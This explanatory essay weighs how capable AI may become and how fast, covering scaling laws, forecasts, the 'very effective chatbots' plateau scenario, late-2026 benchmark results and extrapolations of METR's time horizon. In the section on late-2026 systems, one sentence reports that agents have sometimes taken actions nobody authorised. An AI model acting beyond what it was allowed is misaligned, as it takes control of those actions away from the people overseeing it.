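# How powerful AI will become and how soon, and whether it could stay a modest technology

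## Three separate questions about AI's future

General-purpose artificial intelligence is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought it to the general public in late 2022. Almost a billion people now use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. They found little agreement about how the technology will develop. Some researchers and company heads expect AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work within a few years. Others think it may amount to little more than very effective chatbots, which draft, summarise and code under close human direction. Governments have to write laws and plan for jobs despite this disagreement.

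People debating AI's future often conflate three questions: how capable AI systems will become, how fast they will get there, and how much the world will change as a result. Answering one does not settle the others.

Fast progress can stop well short of where it seemed to be heading. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the American space programme as an example in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). NASA began work in 1958, had a person in space by 1961 and put people on the moon by the end of the decade. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base next. Then the programme's share of federal spending halved, and astronauts last walked on the moon in 1972. But much of modern life came to depend on satellites, so space technology's effect on the world kept growing after the moon landings ended.

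A very capable system may also sit unused. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years of regulatory approval, clinical integration and training for doctors before hospitals use it widely. Economists use the term "diffusion" for this spread into actual use, and its speed varies a great deal. Software developers, for example, took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release.

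Whether investors make money is another separate question. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that new technologies normally create bubbles, as railways did. A railway can keep running after its shareholders have lost their money. But disappointing revenue could still affect how capable AI becomes. The computation for one leading training run already costs around $500 million, and companies may cut that spending if revenue falls short, which would slow the gains in ability.

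### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers begin building one with pre-training. They collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Any knowledge of grammar or chemistry the model has comes from these adjustments, not from rules or facts that someone wrote in. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

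Developers then refine the base model. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that meet some standard and penalises those that do not. The standard can be human preference, which teaches a model to answer politely and to the point. It can also be an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to make its R1 model. It gave an existing model many hard problems and, when the model got one right, trained it to do more of whatever it had done. No human has to write out the solutions. The method is limited because a business strategy or a piece of historical writing has no answer key, and experts disagree about how far skills from mathematics and programming carry over to such work.

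This stage used little computation at first. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put it at 3.75% of the pre-training computation for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. The amount grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

The third ingredient is the computation a model uses after training, when it answers a question. A reasoning system generates intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a confident explanation. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. More steps take more computation, so what a model can do depends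 partly on how much its user is willing to spend per question.

The systems described so far are chatbots, which return an answer and leave the next move to a person. An agent is a model with added software that lets it act, such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run programs. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and plans again, over many rounds, towards a goal that a user has set. This makes reliability far more important. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and nothing repairs the failures, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. Evidence up to December 2025 showed that even a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. A dependable agent could have larger effects than a chatbot because it could take over parts of someone's work rather than just speed it up.

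### Why more computation has brought more ability

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. Companies pay for it because of a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured across many models of different sizes. They tracked the loss, a number that is high when the true next token surprises the model and low when the model has predicted it well. When developers divide the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, loss follows a power law:

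L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant. The small exponent means steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The steadiness of the curve impressed investors. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so developers could use cheap experiments to estimate what an expensive one would achieve.

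Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, which is what users care about, and later evidence is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on just 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell with scale, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch. They acknowledge that better measurement may remove some of this irregularity. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that loss does track ability as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Together, this evidence suggests that extra compute has made models better in general, but that it remains hard to predict when a particular skill will appear.

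Reinforcement learning has a curve of its own, and this one has a ceiling built in. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped function of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute needed for half the gain, and B the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a training run on mathematics problems and extended it to 100,000. The run stayed close to the extension. The ceiling depended on the method. Changing the numerical precision in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably unless a run is long enough to approach it. A flattening curve may therefore show the limit of one training method without showing how well the next would do.

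The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Researchers still do not know why they hold. One popular idea is that the data already contain power laws, which the models reproduce. Theorists have shown this for simpler statistical methods, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well those cases represent language models.

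The trend must level off somewhere, because language is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their equations would fail at or before about 10²⁴ calculations, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶. This shows that predicting the end of a trend is also an extrapolation, though it doesn't show that the original equations still hold, because training methods have changed a good deal since 2020. A model can also improve as the scaling laws predict and still disappoint as a product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as those laws implied.

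### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* works through Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a well-known proponent of early dates, and his single most likely year is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then, because so much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years. His median is 2030, so he thinks the system is about as likely to arrive by that year as after it. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

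The 2030 forecast spreads across several American presidential terms, with a 28% chance during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Most people who hear only "2030" will imagine a narrower range, something like 2029 to 2031. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

The event a forecast predicts matters as much as the date. Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, but forecasters use different tests for it. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of the gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's is real disagreement, and part may come from predicting different events.

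A range of forecasts can reflect one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people. Carlini is himself uncertain: he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only got cheaper and somewhat better. Disagreement can be harder to see in a summary figure. Suppose the median forecast in a survey of 100 experts is 2040. All of them might have named 2040 while admitting they could be wrong by decades, or 50 might be sure of 2030 and the other 50 sure of 2050. In the second case, nobody believes in 2040, and the early 2030s will show whether the first 50 were right. In practice, individual uncertainty and disagreement occur at once. Forethought compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 and finds that each person's range was broad, that the ranges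 overlapped considerably, and that the combined range was wider than any one person's.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. That 18% doesn't measure how likely AI is to reach that point. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the condition is and what happens without it. Someone who thinks the condition is 40% likely, and gives the speed-up an 18% chance if it holds and 2% if it does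 not, should arrive at about 8%.

A scenario is a coherent story about one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. Unlike a forecast, it usually comes without a probability. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with others, is a scenario of very rapid progress. His own median was already later than 2027 when they were writing it, but many news outlets reported the story as a precise prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030, from a standstill to rapid acceleration, and calls all of them plausible, which doesn't mean they are equally likely.

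The main camps give different combinations of answers. Those who expect a plateau think the abilities of the best systems will stay fairly close to today's, with modest effects as firms adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, the car and the internet. They think its effects could be large but will probably follow the patterns of earlier technologies. Forecasters with long timelines, such as Erdil, expect AI to take over all remote work, but not for decades. Those who foresee a rapid takeoff expect AI systems to help build better ones, so that abilities far beyond human ones arrive soon and change the economy and the balance of power between states in unprecedented ways. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the earliest dates. In early 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most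 likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

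## The "very effective chatbots" outcome and the arguments for a plateau

The phrase "very effective chatbots" describes the low end of expectations for AI and does not belong to any particular theorist. It needs a more precise definition before evidence can count for or against it, because people could stretch the word "chatbot" to cover almost any product.

In the "very effective chatbots" outcome, AI systems do good work on request, such as drafting a letter, writing a short program or summarizing a contract, but a person chooses each task, checks the result and decides what comes next. The systems cannot carry out a project over several days on their own, work out how to act in an unfamiliar setting without instructions, or discover things that specialists do not already know. AI's effects on the economy and society are also no greater than those of an ordinary useful technology.

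In this future, a user gets faster, cheaper and more accurate answers each year but still has to read them with care. A firm buys AI much as it buys spreadsheet software. Its staff finish some tasks sooner, but it keeps hiring for the same jobs. A government can trace little change in its employment or productivity figures to AI, and its regulators deal with familiar harms, such as fraud and privacy breaches. Effects could stay this modest even if AI became very capable, because people may make little use of it.

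The closest published idea is "AI-Fizzle", one of five futures that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched in *Five Worlds of AI* in April 2023. In it, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon and ends up like nuclear power, which excited people at first but decades later had not fulfilled most of its promise. Politics could cause this, as many people think it did for nuclear power, and so could cost. If making systems more reliable takes steeply increasing amounts of data and computation, people will remain cheaper and more dependable for most jobs. AI would still replace some workers and raise productivity, and regulation would not matter much.

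AI-Fizzle is a broader category than very effective chatbots. *AI-Fizzle*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, includes any future in which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. An AI system could run whole projects and put many people out of work and still fit this definition. Forecasters have not ruled out AI-Fizzle. By August 2025, the 245 people who had answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave three of the more dramatic worlds a combined probability of about 75%, which left about 25% for everything else, including AI-Fizzle.

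### Falling returns from larger training runs

The scaling laws show diminishing returns, so progress could fade if companies at some point decline to pay for the next gain.

In late 2024 many people in the industry thought that point had come. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, called it premature to declare scaling dead. Carlini remembers people saying that nothing would surpass GPT-4. When GPT-4.5 appeared in early 2025, he found it only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every benchmark, and he wondered whether developers would now have to spend ten times as much for each small gain.

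Progress continued by another route. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 got better through reinforcement learning and through longer reasoning before each answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that returns on this route would soon fall too. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare two ways of raising a reasoning model's score. The developer can give the model more reinforcement learning, or let it write a longer chain of reasoning for each question. Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much training. If that ratio holds generally, the increase in training has to be the square of the increase in reasoning:

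training increase ≈ (reasoning increase)²

Companies could afford the first gains because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of the budget. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training. He thought another tenfold increase was possible after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could train on that scale. By his ratio, the combined hundredfold increase would help about as much as letting a model reason ten times longer. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Once companies had used up that increase, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

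Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. A later case supports the point about cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the company's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a combined index of ability for about 15% of the cost per task. But making an existing ability cheaper is different from creating a new one, and Ord's forecast only begins in 2027.

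Talk of a halt in AI progress returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people who had waited for it. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their work after the release. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called it strange that an update to one product could change people's view of AI's whole trajectory. They saw GPT-5 mainly as an effort to make existing abilities easier to use. Hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their first release, and GPT-5 switched automatically between quick answers and slower reasoning. They expect AI to change society slowly because people and organisations adapt slowly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count for much against their view.

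Better evidence on large training runs came in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company sets aside for testing. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the sample, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 40% for GPT-4 and more than 45% for the newest models.

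*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to how little pre-training improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So the sceptics of late 2024 were right that pre-training at OpenAI was advancing slowly, but they mistook a slow stretch for the end of pre-training progress. Reasoning methods, which this measure does not capture, were producing much of the progress at the time. In a short commentary, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) takes the new figures as confirmation that pre-training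 still works.

The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, one company and one kind of text. Training on more code would lower this loss without necessarily improving the models at anything else, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain because no model could predict some of the text. These figures make it hard to argue that a plateau had begun by late 2026, but they are too few to show how long the faster pace will last.

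### Limits of data and power

Larger models also need more training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and data at the same rate, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year, and 25 times as much after four years. The supply of human-written text does not grow that fast. Carlini lists a shortage of data among the things that could end the current run of progress, along with a shortage of compute and a loss of funding.

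Models can make some of their own training material. Go programs became very strong by playing against themselves, and Carlini compares this with how DeepSeek trained R1 on its own successful answers. He also cites research on language models that learned chess from weak players' games and then played at a higher level than any game in their training data. But a game has a winner, and a computer can often check the answer to a mathematics problem. Without such a test, a model that trains on its own output may learn its own mistakes.

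Power is a more physical constraint. Chips do not become five times better every year, so developers also need more chips and more electricity to run them. Power plants and grid connections can take years to build. Carlini recalls that computers once ran on vacuum tubes, and that no engineer could have packed a million of those into a square inch, but transistors removed that limit. Engineers may find a similar way around today's limits, though this example doesn't show when. A power shortage would probably slow progress before stopping it, since better methods get more out of the same chips. OpenAI credits the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation.

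### Skills that do not spread beyond checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. If the skills it produces don't extend beyond mathematics and programming, AI could become superhuman in a few fields and remain mediocre at most office work. Sutskever, who heads an AI company, thinks the underlying weakness is deep. Years after ChatGPT's release, he said, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

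The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who quotes him, develops the argument in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do arithmetic, but an AI system can have an advanced ability without the simpler ones it would imply in a person. Mitchell describes a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't change the total of 190, but all the models did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

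High scores can therefore mislead. Mitchell points out that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. She also describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. She concludes that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in real use. Her examples come from older models, however, so they are better evidence for how to test AI than for what it can do now.

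Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, writing that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it trains. Mitchell gives a reason: people learn by exploring and intervening in the world, with bodies and goals of their own, whereas a language model passively predicts text. Sutskever gave a good reply in 2023. He argued that a network has to learn about the world that text describes, including people's motives, to predict the text accurately. Developers have also moved beyond training on language alone by using reinforcement learning, which lets a model act and learn from the results. LeCun may still be right that the result does not resemble human intelligence, but a system can do a great deal of human work without thinking as people do.

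Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks dependable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, like those used in older AI programs, and in 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The most interesting evidence on his argument comes from a test of unfamiliar situations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, describes how the model handled small puzzle games that came without instructions. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Marcus can fairly take this as support for the value of symbols, but it counts against his expectation that people would have to build them into neural networks.

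Carlini once held a similar view. He thought language models would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he was wrong. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, along with a result that would change their mind. He still suspects that some limit exists but says he has no idea what it is.

Results from ordinary professional work suggest that skills spread, but unevenly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from an internal test using consulting, finance and design projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. But Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI, says in *AI #197* that he found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and that he mostly kept using an older model from Anthropic.

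### No lasting learning after training

A language model does not improve with practice the way a new employee does over the first few months, because its weights normally stay fixed after release. It can use material in its context, such as the conversation so far or a file of notes, but it loses what it learned from that material once the material is gone. This could limit AI to the kind of work a firm would give a talented temporary worker, which doesn't require knowing the firm well.

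Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much of this problem engineers can solve without changing a model's weights. OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored badly on the test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The score tripled after OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories to make room for more. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

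In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. Better memory within a task therefore made up for much of what had looked like an inability to learn. The games do not show whether the same approach works for a job that takes months to master, where the useful lessons may be hard to recognise and harder to write down.

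### The outcome against the systems of late 2026

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests in the table below. The other scores are OpenAI's own.

| Test | Task | Model and date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness, about $26,000 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The same games | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% | Harness that preserves reasoning, about $19,000 |
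| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Very hard mathematics problems | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | Second version of the test |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on an ordinary computer | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 72.6% | About 40 minutes per task |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 62.5% | Counts only questions answered correctly on all five attempts |

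ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on the claim about ability. The two earlier versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, measured what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls passive fluid intelligence. In the third, the system must explore, discover the goal and plan towards it. People can solve every game, so the test requires no exotic ability. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It also cost less when it reasoned harder, because it wasted fewer moves. On the standard harness, a medium setting cost about $48,000 and scored only 38.6%. The result shows that a system can work out what to do in a new setting without instructions. It does not establish AGI, because a set of small puzzle games covers very little of what people can learn to do.

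The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and Mitchell's warning about leaked test questions applies to it as to any fixed benchmark. Problems that nobody had solved are better evidence, since no training data could contain the answers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering a network with loops so that each connection lies on exactly two. Pachocki writes that a later model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, resolved one question after another that mathematicians at the company had thought about for years. Aaronson and Barak did not expect such results if AI fizzled, and they put AI that proves hard theorems in "Futurama", a world where AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one.

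Systems can now also work for longer without help. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary software, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in about half the time per task. Most evidence on long programming projects comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, though outsiders cannot easily check that. Agents have also sometimes taken actions that nobody authorised, which software that only answers questions could hardly do.

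The first half of the benchmark therefore no longer holds. Some systems no longer need a person to choose each step, and at least in mathematics they appear to have found things specialists did not know.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered only 62.5% of the analyst questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must be higher, but if the attempts are independent it can be at most about 91%, the rate if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). A firm that has to check every spreadsheet because at least one answer in eleven is wrong will save much less labour than one would expect from the mathematics scores. For work of this kind, AI could still fizzle because of the cost of reliability, as Aaronson and Barak describe.

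A halt could also begin now. Progress might slow from 2027 for Ord's reasons or because investors withdraw, and one of the OECD's scenarios for 2030 is called "Progress Stalls". There was no sign of a halt in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That was about eight points above GPT-6 Astra. A halt at this point would leave the world with agents that can already do some long tasks alone. Carlini described a plateau when the systems were much weaker. In his version, models still become cheaper and spread into more products for years, which matters a great deal but doesn't change the future of humanity.

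## Extending a measured trend with METR's time horizon

One way to estimate how capable AI will be in 2028 is to extend a trend in past measurements. The best-known measure used for this is METR's time horizon. Forecasting panels predict its future values, and scenarios of rapid takeoff and the OECD's scenarios draw on it. Because it is measured in hours, it can keep growing, while most benchmarks give a percentage that stops being informative once models approach 100.

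### How METR arrives at a number of hours

METR first times people on self-contained computer tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR uses the geometric mean, four hours, as the length of the task. The tasks range from single steps that take a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test is both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for recent ones, and that human time puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

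METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seem to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step, which is also a reason to expect long tasks to be harder for AI.

An agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a review of its statistics, METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results. In a simpler but equivalent form, it is:

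p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

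### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the series in January, using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table uses this revised version, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
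|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
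| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Mythos Preview.

The first five rows predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

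The change of tasks in January had mattered more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR's estimate is 89 days since 2024 and still 196 days since 2019.

The horizon has grown under any of these revisions. Even if GPT-4 was at the top of its interval and Mythos Preview at the bottom of its own, the horizon would have grown more than seventyfold in about three years, doubling every six months.

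### Extending the line to the end of 2028

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(days / d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, "days" is the time that has passed since then, and d is the doubling time in days. Opus 4.6 supplies a starting point of 12 hours in early February 2026. From there to the end of 2028 is about 1,060 days. The table applies three doubling times: one close to the seven-month trend since 2019, one of four months, and METR's estimate since 2024. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

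| Doubling time | Doublings in 1,060 days | Horizon at the end of 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5.1 | About 420 hours | Two and a half months |
| 122 days | 8.7 | About 4,950 hours | Two and a half years |
| 89 days | 11.9 | About 46,000 hours | Some 23 years |

The shortest doubling time is less than half the longest, but it produces a horizon about 110 times as long. People who agree on every measurement so far can therefore make very different forecasts for 2028, depending on when they think the relevant trend begins. Even for the trend since 2023 alone, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a horizon of anywhere from seven working months to almost six working years.

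An error in the starting point matters less. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, and the projected horizon is uncertain by the same factor, however far the trend is extended. With a four-month doubling time, that factor shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about 15 months.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time were 122 days until the end of 2026 and 244 days after that, roughly the slowing Ord expects, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be about 620 hours, or less than four working months. METR prefers an exponential curve to one that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of a levelling curve also looks exponential, so a good fit to past data cannot show when the growth will end.

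Cotra's own forecast tests this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median above that, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up recently, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and by early March she thought she had been much too conservative.

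The latest update suggests she was right to revise. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's chart to newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

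GPT-6 Astra came out about 210 days after Opus 4.6. Over that period, the time horizon would have grown to 24 hours if it doubled every 207 days, 40 hours if every 122 days, and 62 hours if every 89 days. Astra's time horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, so the 122-day trend fit best. This is only one comparison, and METR had added new tasks in the meantime, a change that had also shifted the trend in January. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6 onward, it will reach nearly five working years by the end of 2028.

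A horizon of 23 working years (46,000 hours) is hard to interpret. METR counts something as one long task only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. Few human projects of 46,000 hours qualify, and nobody could time several people each doing the same one.

### How firm the recent measurements are

In a post for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision. The measure is least precise for long tasks, the range the newest models have reached. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those, while researchers estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes in an article on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none takes more than 30. METR calls any value above 16 hours on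 this set unreliable.

METR thinks about 80% of its task length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, since some are in that group only because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this is very uncertain, but one of METR's attempts reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The same correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

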